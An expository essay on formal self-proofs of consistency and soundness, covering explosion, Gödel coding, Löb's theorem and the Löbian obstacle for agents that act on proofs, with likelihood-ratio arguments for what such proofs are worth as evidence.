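# Self-proofs of safety: why an inconsistent theory can prove itself sound, and what such a proof is worth

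## What it means for a theory to prove something about itself

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them, exact enough that a machine can check every derivation. Some theories can express claims about their own derivations, including claims that the theory has a good property, such as never yielding a contradiction or having only true theorems. A self-proof is a proof, within the theory, that it has such a property. The term also covers a proof by an agent, in the theory it reasons with, that the agent itself is safe.

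A theory that contains a contradiction proves every sentence, including one stating that the theory is consistent, so judging what a self-proof is worth is harder than it looks. Logicians first studied this problem for the sake of mathematics. It arose again in the design of agents that must approve themselves or a successor before they act, and it bears on what AI systems report about their own safety.

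### Theories, proofs and theorems

A very small theory of arithmetic is enough to show the parts. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert’s Program and Infinity*, builds one from the sign 0, a mark ′ for "the next number", and the signs + and ×. One is then 0′ and two is 0′′. Two of its six arithmetical axioms fix addition, with t and s standing for any terms:

(t + 0) = t

(t + s′) = (t + s)′

Two axioms cover addition: t + 0 is t, and t plus the successor of s is the successor of t + s. Another two cover multiplication in the same way. Under the remaining two, zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Zach adds the usual axioms for identity and for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and a single rule of inference, modus ponens, which allows B to be inferred from A and "if A then B".

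A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof. In this theory a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes five lines:

1. (0′ + 0′) = (0′ + 0)′. This is the second addition axiom, with 0′ for t and 0 for s.
2. (0′ + 0) = 0′. This is the first addition axiom.
3. If (0′ + 0) = 0′, then if (0′ + 0′) = (0′ + 0)′, then (0′ + 0′) = 0′′. This is an identity axiom: equals may replace equals.
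4. If (0′ + 0′) = (0′ + 0)′, then (0′ + 0′) = 0′′. From lines 2 and 3.
5. (0′ + 0′) = 0′′. From lines 1 and 4.

A program can check the list without understanding addition, because it only has to compare the shape of each line with the axioms and with the lines above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* includes in its definition of a formal system the requirement that an algorithm can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules.

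Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It includes the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", and induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. Induction supplies one axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given statement is an axiom is still routine.

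Zach also shows that the small theory without quantifiers is consistent. Every term has a value that anyone can compute, so every equation is either true or false. The axioms are all true and modus ponens preserves truth, so every theorem is true. Since "not 0 = 0" is false, it is not a theorem. Zach gives this proof from outside the theory. Without quantifiers or variables, the theory has no sentence about all of its own proofs, so the question of a self-proof does not arise.

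### Proofs as numbers

PA has such sentences, even though it is only about numbers, because formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers. The logician Kurt Gödel introduced this kind of coding. Many codes work, as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

One simple code assigns 1 to the sign 0, 2 to the successor mark, 3 to the equals sign, and further numbers to the other signs. To code a string, take the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, raise each to the number of the sign in that place, and multiply. The formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. The formula 0 = 1, written in full as 0 = 0′, becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ × 7² = 13,230. Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in exactly one way, so we can recover the string from its code. The same method codes a list of formulas, with the codes of its lines as the exponents. The formula 0 = 0 is an identity axiom and hence a one-line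 proof of itself, and that proof has the code 2²⁷⁰, a number of 82 digits. With this coding, "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" is a relation between two numbers, and we can calculate whether it holds for any given x and y, just as we can calculate whether x divides y.

Write Prf(x, y) for the arithmetical formula that expresses this relation for a theory T, and ⌜A⌝ for the code of a sentence A. Even a modest theory of arithmetic proves Prf for each pair of numbers that stands in the relation and proves its negation for each pair that does not. "T proves A" becomes "there is an x such that Prf(x, ⌜A⌝)", or Prov(⌜A⌝) for short. The consistency sentence of T is then

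Con(T): for all x, not Prf(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝)

or in words: no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. Under the code above it is a claim about how the whole numbers stand to 13,230. The sentence is lopsided in a way that matters later. If it is false, one number refutes it, and anyone can check that number. If it is true, no amount of checking number by number will establish it.

The soundness schema makes a stronger claim. It consists of all sentences of the form

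Prov(⌜A⌝) → A

with one for each sentence A: "if T proves A, then A". It has to be a list because the single sentence "every theorem of T is true" would need a formula that picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, and the logician Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic has no such formula. Con(T) follows from one item on the list. Take 0 = 1 for A. The item reads "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1"; but 0 = 1 is refutable in T, so T does not prove 0 = 1, and that is Con(T). Some items come free, since T can trivially prove "if T proves A, then A" wherever it already proves A. Löb's theorem is the result that a theory as strong as PA proves no others.

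### Consistent, sound, safe

A theory is inconsistent if it proves both a sentence and its negation, and consistent otherwise. It is sound if all its theorems about the whole numbers are true. An inconsistent theory of arithmetic is always unsound, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

The reverse does not hold, as a five-hour clock shows. Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, points out that one can postulate 5 = 0 without contradiction if the other axioms are weak enough. If weemove the axiom that zero comes after no number from the six above and add 5 = 0, every axiom in the new list is true on a dial marked 0 to 4. No contradiction follows from the list, even though 5 = 0 is false of the whole numbers.

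A second example is closer to self-proof. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, adds the axiom "not Con(PA)" to PA to get a theory U. If U were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So U is consistent if PA is. But U is unsound, because it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no such number exists. For each particular number, though, U proves that that number does not code such a proof. Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, so U also proves "not Con(U)". An unsound theory may therefore wrongly prove itself inconsistent, as Koskensilta (2006) points out in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*.

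Safety, unlike soundness, is a property of a system that acts in the world. Suppose a controller opens a valve whenever T proves a certain sentence about the pressure in a tank. The controller is safe if its actions never take the pressure over the limit. Before T can prove that the controller is safe, engineers have to describe the tank, the valve and the controller in numbers, and the sentence that T proves is about their description. If T is sound, the sentence is true of the description. Whether it is true of the tank depends on how well the description fits, which no property of T can determine. Paulson goes further and argues that nobody should use formal logic to reason directly about real-world situations. That seems too strong for engineered systems with good models, but Paulson is right that the weak point is the link between the formal description and the real system.

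So neither soundness nor safety implies the other. A controller whose valve is welded shut is safe whatever T proves, even if T is inconsistent.

Whether a theory's consistency guarantees that a claim it proves is true depends on the form of the claim. The claim "at no step does the modelled pressure pass the limit" can be checked at each step by calculation. If it is false, the pressure passes the limit at some step, and a theory with a little arithmetic proves this by calculating that step. If the theory also proved the general claim, it would contradict itself. So a consistent theory with that much arithmetic proves a claim of this form only if it is true. Consistency does not give the same guarantee for "sooner or later the controller closes the valve". No single step refutes this claim, and a consistent but unsound theory can prove it even if the valve stays open forever, just as U proves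 the existence of a number that does not exist.

### From one contradiction to every sentence

An unsound theory such as U still leaves most falsehoods unproved; it never proves 0 = 1. Only an inconsistent theory proves everything. The derivation is short. Let A be a sentence that the theory proves along with its negation, and let B be any sentence whatever:

1. A. The theory proves it.
2. Not A. The theory proves this too.
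3. A or B. From line 1, since an "or" sentence holds if one side holds.
4. B. From lines 2 and 3, since line 2 excludes the first side.

An inconsistent theory T proves every sentence in its language, which logicians call explosion. T therefore proves Con(T), the sentence stating that T is consistent. It also proves both "the controller never passes the limit" and its negation.

Paulson traces the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century Parisian logician, and Tkaczyk (2024), in *The Principle of Explosion in the Stoic Logic*, argues that the logic of the ancient Stoics already allowed it. MacFarlane (2016), in *Relevance Logic*, sets out which steps its opponents reject. Some deny that "A or B" follows from A when B introduces new subject matter. Others accept each step but deny that the steps can be chained together. The approach MacFarlane treats at greatest length rejects the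 move to line 4. If A could be both true and false, "A or B" might be true only because A is true, and then adding "not A" would not establish B. Each of these responses gives up a rule that ordinary mathematics uses constantly. Standard PA uses classical logic and keeps all of these rules.

Paulson has a subtler worry, which is that in the usual systems of natural deduction the step to line 4 already relies on explosion, so the four lines cannot justify the principle to someone who doubts it. His better evidence comes from calculation. Suppose a theory of arithmetic proves 1 = 0. Then for any numbers s and t,

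s = s × 1 = s × 0 = 0 = t × 0 = t × 1 = t

and every equation between numbers is a theorem, with no disputed rule about "or". Con(T) goes the same way in a theory that has a symbol f for the function whose value is 1 if x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and 0 if not. "f(x) = 0, for every x" is then the consistency sentence, and the calculation proves it.

People don't reason this way. MacFarlane borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's distinction between drawing consequences from premises and revising beliefs. Someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs gives up one of them instead of inferring arbitrary claims from the contradiction. A formal theory has no rule for giving up an axiom, and neither does a machine that acts on whatever the theory proves, unless somebody builds one in.

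### Hilbert's programme

Mathematicians wanted consistency proofs because of explosion. Around 1900, the favoured foundation for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, relied on assumptions close to those from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system. David Hilbert put a consistency proof for analysis second on his list of open problems in 1900, and in 1921 he proposed a more general plan. As *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005) summarises it, the plan was to write all of classical mathematics as a formal theory, then prove that theory consistent using only "finitary" means, or elementary reasoning about finite strings of signs. Hilbert wanted to use a small part of mathematics that nobody doubted to secure the large part that some did, rather than rely on a doubtful theory's proof of its own consistency. But finitary reasoning is itself mathematics,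 so one could presumably carry it out inside the large theory T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains. A finitary consistency proof would then become a proof of Con(T) in T, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T is consistent. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert, had already complained in 1925 that the plan would secure consistency but not truth.

### A proof of safety and the fact of safety

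"T proves that T is safe" means that a certain finite list of formulas exists. A checker can verify that list line by line without determining whether any line is true. "T is safe" is a separate claim about what happens when something acts on T's theorems.

A theory can prove a false statement about its own consistency even after we add a true axiom to it. Suppose we add the sentence Con(U), which is true if PA is consistent, to U, the consistent theory that has "not Con(PA)" as an axiom. An argument on the Oxford University Press blog (2016) shows that the enlarged theory is inconsistent. A contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in U, so Con(U) implies Con(PA), and the enlarged theory proves both Con(PA) and its negation. By explosion, it also proves its own consistency, whereas U was consistent and proved its own inconsistency.

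A reader needs the conditional "if T proves that T is safe, then T is safe" to conclude from T's proof that T is in fact safe. This conditional is an instance of the soundness schema for T, and the proof was supposed to show whether T deserves that much trust.

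## The argument that a self-proof tells you nothing

Suppose a reader is unsure whether a theory T is consistent, and a colleague shows her a proof of Con(T) in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T would prove Con(T) even if it were inconsistent. The proof therefore gives her no reason to think T is consistent.

The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* argue that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give "no reason to think that the theory really is consistent".

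The argument applies equally to proofs of the soundness schema and of whatever sentence the engineers wrote to express that their controller is safe. Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* defines a system that can prove its own accuracy as one that proves all sentences of the form "if I prove p, then p". By that definition, every inconsistent system can prove its own accuracy. Smullyan also restates facts about theories as facts about people. One of his characters, a student, becomes inconsistent and comes to believe everything, including that God exists and that God does not. Such a student would sincerely report both that his beliefs were consistent and that they were not.

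De Jongh (2006) reaches a similar verdict in *The Incompleteness Theorems, their content and their meaning*, holding that a consistency proof for T cannot normally increase anyone's confidence in T because it needs methods that T does not contain. That argument depends on Gödel's second theorem and concerns proofs from outside T, while the explosion argument concerns proofs inside T. The explosion argument does not need Gödel's theorems, so it also covers theories too weak for the second theorem to apply.

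If a self-proof tells us nothing, its absence is no loss. People often read Gödel as showing that nobody can know mathematics to be consistent, because ZFC, the standard theory of sets, cannot prove its own consistency. In *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, part of *Gödel on the net*, his web notes on popular misuses of the incompleteness theorems, the logician Torkel Franzén replies that there is no obvious reason to think an arithmetical sentence is knowable only if ZFC proves it. The explosion argument strengthens his reply, since a proof of ZFC's consistency in ZFC would not settle the doubt anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise limits the second theorem to derivations within a given system. Mathematicians do have conclusive arguments for the consistency of many theories, but those arguments are not derivations in the theories themselves.

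### How far a self-proof should move a reader

Likelihood ratios make the argument more exact. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of making it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of making it if the claim is false. A reader updates on the observation by multiplying her odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises her odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

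Suppose she gives T a 0.9 probability of being consistent, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that T belongs to a family of theories that all prove their own consistency, whether or not they are consistent. A self-proof then has probability 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 9 to 1. Counting gives the same answer. If 90 of the 100 theories in a family are consistent and all 100 have a self-proof, then 90 of the 100 self-proofs come from consistent theories.

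Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, uses probabilities to measure rational doubt about a sentence. On that reading, a mathematical sentence can have a probability of 0.9, even though T either contains a contradiction or does not. Nobody has searched all of T's proofs, so a reader can reasonably be unsure which is true.

Explosion makes the probability of a self-proof 1 if T is inconsistent. If T is consistent, the probability depends on the kind of theory but is at most 1, so the ratio is also at most 1. If only half of the consistent theories in the family had a self-proof, the ratio would be 0.5, the odds would fall to 4.5 to 1, and the probability that T is consistent would drop from 0.9 to about 0.82. The existence of a self-proof of consistency can therefore lower the reader's confidence or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

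In classical logic, a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence of its language that it does not prove. An inconsistent theory therefore proves every sentence, so the bare fact that T proves a sentence, whether Con(T) or any other, is never evidence that T is consistent. A reader who somehow knew that T does not prove Con(T) would know that T is consistent. But no single proof in T can show her that Con(T) is unprovable in T, because that is a claim about all of T's proofs.

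### A sentence that every theory extending PA proves about itself

The family in which every theory has a self-proof was made up for the arithmetic. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) gives a real case where the ratio is exactly 1. The case covers every theory T that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can list, whether or not T is consistent.

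Write A(g) for "g does not code a proof in T of 0 = 1". Con(T) is then "for all g, A(g)". Weaver's sentence is slightly different:

for all g, Prov(⌜A(g)⌝)

or in words: for each number g, T proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. (Inside the corner brackets, g stands for the numeral of the number in question.) T proves this sentence by the following reasoning, which PA is strong enough to formalise:

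1. Take any number g. Either it codes a proof in T of 0 = 1, or it does not.
2. Suppose it does not. A finite calculation confirms this, and the calculation can serve as a proof in T. So T proves A(g).
3. Suppose it does. Then T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent, so T proves every sentence. So T proves A(g).
4. T proves A(g) in both cases, and g could be any number.

The number 2²⁷⁰, which coded the one-line proof of 0 = 0 in the previous section, shows how the second step works. Factorising it shows that the proof's last line has code 270, while the code of 0 = 1 is 13,230. So 2²⁷⁰ does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and writing out the calculation gives a proof of that fact in T.

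The third step uses explosion inside the theory. We do not need to establish which of the two cases holds for a given g, because a contradiction in T would supply the required proof.

Weaver's sentence is true of every theory of this kind, consistent or not, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. If T is consistent, each A(g) is true and a calculation proves it. If T is inconsistent, some number h codes a proof of 0 = 1, which makes A(h) false. T still proves A(h), so Weaver's sentence still holds, but T also proves the negation of A(h) by calculation.

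Three theories from the previous section each prove Weaver's sentence about themselves, although PA is sound, U is consistent but unsound, and U with the further axiom Con(U) is inconsistent. So a reader who gave one of them a 0.9 probability of being consistent should still give it 0.9 after checking the proof.

Weaver's sentence is that T can prove of each number that it does not code a contradiction. Inferring Con(T), that no number codes a contradiction, requires assuming that what T proves about each number is true, which is the soundness schema again. Weaver discusses this inference because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who were thinking about machines that act on proofs, had asked whether a theory could be built to allow it. He shows that no consistent theory of this kind can allow it, since the theory would then prove its own consistency.

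Evidence that looks stronger has the same flaw. Franzén points out that for every finite list of ZFC's axioms, ZFC proves that the list is consistent. This looks like strong evidence that ZFC is consistent, because any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms. But if ZFC is inconsistent, some finite list of its axioms leads to a contradiction, and ZFC still proves that this list is consistent. ZFC proves these theorems whether or not it is consistent, so they cannot help a reader decide whether it is. Franzén does not claim otherwise, and describes consistency proofs for ZFC as resting on the observation that its axioms are true. Detlefsen reports the corresponding result about finite lists of axioms for PA and for the set theory ZF, and credits it to Andrzej Mostowski.

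### Why proofs of other claims are good evidence

Mathematicians routinely rely on proofs without first establishing that their axioms are consistent. If a proof in T is good evidence about prime numbers or pressure valves, it may seem arbitrary to ignore a proof in T about T itself.

To see the difference, imagine a controller that runs a fixed program and does not use T. An engineer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the controller being safe and 0.9 to T being consistent, and treats the two as independent. She then learns that T proves "the modelled pressure does not pass the limit at any step". A consistent theory with a little arithmetic proves a claim of this form only if the claim is true. Suppose a consistent T would prove it for 80 per cent of safe controllers. An inconsistent T would prove it for every controller, safe or not.

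| | Probability of a proof if T is consistent | Probability of a proof if T is inconsistent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller safe | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 |
| Controller unsafe | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.82 divided by 0.10, or 8.2, so the engineer's probability that the controller is safe rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. She has learned a good deal, even though she is not certain of T.

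The proof that the controller is safe is informative because of the zero in the table. If the controller is unsafe, T is still probably consistent, and a consistent T would have no such proof. When the claim is instead "T is consistent", the case that produced the zero, a false claim and a consistent T, is impossible. If this claim is false, T is inconsistent and a proof of the claim is certain to exist.

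In the same example, the engineer's probability that T is consistent falls from 0.9 to about 0.78. This follows from the rule that a theorem is never evidence that the theory proving it is consistent. The drop is large here only because the engineer thought a consistent T might well have no such proof.

Many cases lie between these two. A controller that opens its valve whenever T proves a certain sentence will open it at any pressure if T is inconsistent. Such a controller is more likely to be unsafe if T is inconsistent, so T's proof that it is safe is worth less. If a contradiction in T were the only thing that could make the controller unsafe, the proof would be worth no more than a proof of Con(T).

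This can also be explained without probabilities. A proof persuades by deriving a conclusion the reader had not yet accepted from premises she has her own reasons to accept. The axioms behind 1 + 1 = 2 are such premises, since anyone can test them by counting. Detlefsen calls a consistency proof trivial if anyone with rational doubts about its conclusion would have just as much doubt about its premises. His example is the one-line proof that takes Con(T) as its premise. A longer proof that needs all of T is not much better for someone who doubts T, since she wanted to establish that T's axioms are reliable together.

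Someone who already trusts the axioms doesn't need the proof either. Gödel observed in a 1951 lecture, quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, that anyone who perceives a set of axioms to be correct perceives with the same certainty that they are consistent.

The harder case is a reader who trusts some of T's axioms and doubts others. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms. If a proof of Con(T) used only axioms she trusts, she ought to believe it, even though it can also be written in T. Hilbert hoped for such a proof. Detlefsen gives a reason to expect that the trusted part will often be smaller than it looks. People often accept a particular induction axiom of PA only because it is an instance of the induction schema. Their confidence in that axiom can then be no higher than their confidence in the whole schema. So a proof that uses a single instance of induction may require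 the reader to trust the whole schema, unless she has a separate reason to believe that instance.

### Contradictions too deep to reach

So far, the observation has been that a proof of Con(T) exists. But readers see only proofs that somebody has found. A theory may contain a contradiction so deep that nobody will ever derive it, in which case nobody can use it to derive Con(T) either.

Franzén's 2005 guide to Gödel's theorem, quoted on the web page *more gödel*, gives an example of how this could happen. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Adding it to PA as an axiom gives a theory that is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true, and Franzén remarks that we have no inkling of how to see from outside that it is. Suppose the first exception is an even number N with 40 digits. The theory is then inconsistent, because PA can refute the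 conjecture by calculation. But the direct calculation has to show, for every prime p up to half of N, that N − p is not prime, and there are more than 10³⁶ such primes. A shorter refutation might exist, but there is no guarantee of one. Mathematicians could work in this theory for centuries without finding the contradiction.

If someone presents a fifty-page proof of Con(T) in a theory like this, they did not get it by explosion from a known contradiction. The reader now has to compare how likely a short self-proof is to turn up if T is consistent with how likely it is if T has a deep contradiction. Explosion no longer makes the second probability equal to 1, so the ratio of the first to the second could in principle exceed 1. If the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, the ratio would be 3, and a reader who started with 0.9 confidence that T is consistent would move to about 0.96.

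This is a real gap in the argument as its holders usually state it. But to use it, the reader needs a reason to think that a deep contradiction makes short self-proofs rarer, and it is hard to see one. A short proof depends on a few axioms and a few steps, and a contradiction 10³⁶ lines away doesn't block it. The length of the proof of Weaver's sentence depends on how complicated T's axioms are to describe, not on where a contradiction lies. A theory with an axiom asserting its own consistency has a one-line self-proof, however deep its contradictions are. In both cases the ratio is again 1, even for a reader who will only ever see short proofs.

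A long search that finds no contradiction is better evidence. Suppose the search would have exposed half of the inconsistent theories the reader might be dealing with. A consistent theory always passes and an inconsistent one passes half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and her probability that the theory is consistent rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If she also finds a short self-proof, she should raise it further only if consistent theories are more likely to contain one than the inconsistent theories that survived the search. For theories as strong as PA they are not, because a consistent one has no proof of Con(T) of any length.

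## The argument that a self-proof counts against the theory

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory at least as strong as PA cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory can, because it proves everything. A theory of this strength therefore proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent, so such a proof counts against the theory.

Peter Smith (2008), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, applies this to ZFC. If ZFC proved its own consistency, the proof would not convince a sceptic, and it would show that ZFC is inconsistent. Explosion alone explains why the sceptic would be unconvinced. Explaining why the proof would show inconsistency takes more work, and a short argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

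### Three conditions on the provability formula

Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves A". Löb's theorem depends on three facts about this formula, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays established D1 and D2, and Löb introduced D3, according to Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*.

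The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why PA meets all three conditions. If PA proves A, some number codes the proof. A finite calculation confirms that the number codes a proof of A, and PA can carry out any such calculation, which gives D1. D2 holds because a proof of "A → B" followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 requires PA to prove that whenever a proof of A exists, so does a proof that it exists. This amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work by the textbook's estimate.

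Conditions D1 to D3 concern what T can prove about the existence of proofs. They do not include the soundness schema, □A → A, and none of them allows T to derive that what it proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel had used a sentence that states its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered with the more general result that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. He credits this formulation to the journal's referee.

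The proof needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Löb constructs it by substitution. Let s(m, n) be the code of the formula we get by putting the numeral for n in place of the variable in the formula with code m. Let f be the code of the formula "Prov(s(x, x)) → A". Replacing x with the numeral for f gives the sentence L, which is "Prov(s(f, f)) → A". The code of L is s(f, f), because we made L by putting the numeral for f into the formula with code f. So L refers to its own code, although the language has no sign meaning "this sentence".

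Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → A). By the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → A). From line 1, by D1 and D2.
3. □L → (□□L → □A). From line 2, by D2.
4. □L → □□L. This is D3.
5. □L → □A. From lines 3 and 4.
6. □A → A. This is the assumption.
7. □L → A. From lines 5 and 6.
8. L. From lines 1 and 7.
9. □L. From line 8, by D1.
10. A. From lines 7 and 9.

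Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem T proves H.

Löb points out that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language, using the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If the sentence is true, then A is true. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because □ means provability instead of truth. Line 6 is available only for those A that T already proves.

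The assumption □A → A has to be a theorem of T, not merely true. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* makes a puzzle out of this. Löb's theorem seems to give "if (□A → A), then A" for every A, which implies "if A is not provable, then A". Since 2 = 1 is not provable, it would follow that 2 = 1. Larry D'Anna, one of the readers who solved the puzzle, replied that the theorem leads from a proof of □A → A to a proof of A, not from □A → A itself to A. The faulty argument fails at line 9 of the list above, because D1 applies only to theorems of T. If □A → A is only an extra hypothesis, line 8 shows only that L follows from that hypothesis.

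So a person can believe that T is sound, and accept "if T proves A, then A" for every A, without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if T proves all these sentences about itself.

### The second theorem and the reader's odds

Gödel's second theorem follows if we put 0 = 1 for A. Con(T) is the sentence "not □(0 = 1)". Suppose T proves it:

1. Not □(0 = 1). This is Con(T).
2. □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. From line 1, since a conditional holds if its "if" part is false.
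3. 0 = 1. From line 2, by Löb's theorem.

T also proves that 0 is not 1, so T is inconsistent. A theory that proves the whole soundness schema is inconsistent for the same reason, because line 2 is an instance of that schema.

The reader in the earlier example gave T a 0.9 probability of being consistent. If T is at least as strong as PA, the probability that it has a self-proof is 1 when T is inconsistent and 0 when it is consistent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0, and finding a self-proof lowers her probability that T is consistent from 0.9 to 0. Among 100 such theories, 90 of them consistent, only the ten inconsistent ones have a self-proof.

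This also settles the case of the fifty-page self-proof in a theory whose contradictions might be too hard for anyone to find. For a theory this strong, the proof of Löb's theorem shows how to turn the self-proof into a derivation of 0 = 1. The derivation mainly adds the dozen or so pages for D3 and a calculation, at line 9, that checks a proof we already have. With a compact code for proofs, that calculation is not astronomically long, so anyone who has found the self-proof can find a contradiction too.

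A reader should give the theory's consistency a probability of exactly 0 only if they have no doubt about the proof, and readers of long proofs usually have some. Suppose that people announce a faulty self-proof for one consistent theory in 1,000, and a self-proof of some kind for one inconsistent theory in 10. The likelihood ratio is then 0.001 divided by 0.1, or 0.01. A reader who gave consistency a probability of 0.9 before the announcement should lower it to about 0.08. But a reader who began at 0.9999, as someone might for PA, should lower it only to about 0.99 and conclude that the proof probably contains a mistake.

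Łukasz Stępień makes such an announcement in a comment under the Oxford University Press blog post about inconsistency claims, advertising a 2017 paper that he says proves the consistency of arithmetic within arithmetic itself. If his system is as strong as PA and his consistency sentence is the standard one, then either the proof is wrong or arithmetic is inconsistent. An error in Gödel's theorem is implausible, since *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked version.

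If PA proved every instance of its own soundness schema, it would prove the one for 0 = 1, and we would know that PA was inconsistent. Proving them all would therefore count against PA, although Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes the unprovable instances as sentences that "would increase massively our confidence in it". But the lack of these proofs is no cause for alarm. Smith argues that we have no well-grounded worry about ZFC for a consistency proof to settle, since decades of intensive study have turned up no contradiction.

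The second theorem also applies to some proofs of safety. The controller described earlier opens a valve whenever T proves a certain sentence about the pressure. Suppose T can prove that this controller is unsafe if T is inconsistent. Then T proves "if the controller is safe, T is consistent", so a proof in T that the controller is safe would yield a proof in T of Con(T), which exists only if T is inconsistent. A controller that runs a fixed program without consulting T doesn't have this problem. The general form of the problem for agents that act on proofs is called the Löbian obstacle.

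### A theory built to affirm itself

Adding Con(PA) to PA gives a theory that proves PA consistent, but not one that proves itself consistent. For that, the new axiom has to be about the theory that contains it. Solovay gave a way to write such an axiom. The substitution that produced L also produces a sentence φ for which PA proves

φ ↔ Con(PA + φ)

or in words: φ is true exactly when adding φ to PA gives a consistent theory. Let T be PA + φ. T has φ as an axiom, so T proves Con(PA + φ), and that is Con(T).

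T seems harmless, since it adds to ordinary arithmetic only the sentence φ, which says that adding it causes no contradiction. But by the second theorem T must be inconsistent, and Löb's theorem shows why. A theory PA + φ is inconsistent exactly when PA proves "not φ". So φ is equivalent to "PA does not prove 'not φ'", and "not φ" is equivalent to "PA proves 'not φ'". That makes "not φ" one of Henkin's sentences, which state their own provability. By Löb's theorem, PA proves all such sentences. PA therefore refutes φ, and since T contains both PA and φ, T is inconsistent.

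Choosing a different axiom would not help, because any sentence that lets an extension of PA prove its own consistency makes the extension inconsistent.

### A consistent theory that proves itself inconsistent

The reversed axiom is a sentence ν that PA proves equivalent to "PA + ν is inconsistent". PA + ν is consistent if PA is, although ν looks like a worse axiom to add than φ. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that PA proves ν equivalent to "not Con(PA)", so PA + ν is the theory U from before.

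Logicians call U ω-inconsistent, because it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 and also disproves this for each particular number. U yields no contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the disproofs. All the axioms of U are true in certain structures that contain elements besides the ordinary whole numbers, and one of these extra elements serves as the code.

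Someone who doubts that PA is consistent may not find this example convincing. Solovay suggests replacing PA with Robinson's Q, a much weaker theory without induction. The argument can then be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, which logicians generally take as the standard for finitary proof.

For a theory T at least as strong as PA, these are the possible combinations:

| What T proves | T is sound | T is consistent but unsound | T is inconsistent |
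|---|---|---|---|
| Con(T) but not "not Con(T)" | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| "not Con(T)" but not Con(T) | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| Both | Impossible | Impossible | Always |
| Neither | Always | Possible | Impossible |

A sound theory of this strength therefore proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency. A proof of "not Con(T)" is also evidence that T is inconsistent, but it is weaker evidence than a proof of Con(T), which would lower the reader's probability that T is consistent from 0.9 to 0. Suppose her 0.9 consists of 0.85 for "sound" and 0.05 for "consistent but unsound", and that half of the consistent but unsound theories she has in mind prove their own inconsistency. Learning that T proves "not Con(T)" rules out "sound" and leaves 0.025 for "consistent but unsound" against 0.10 for "inconsistent". Her probability that T is consistent falls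 to 0.025 divided by 0.125, or 0.2.

### Adding a claim about consistency

Adding "not Con(T)" to a consistent theory T as strong as PA never produces a contradiction. If it did, T would prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do. Adding Con(T) can produce a contradiction even though Con(T) is true, because a true axiom can conflict with a false one already in the theory. The true sentence Con(U), for example, contradicts U.

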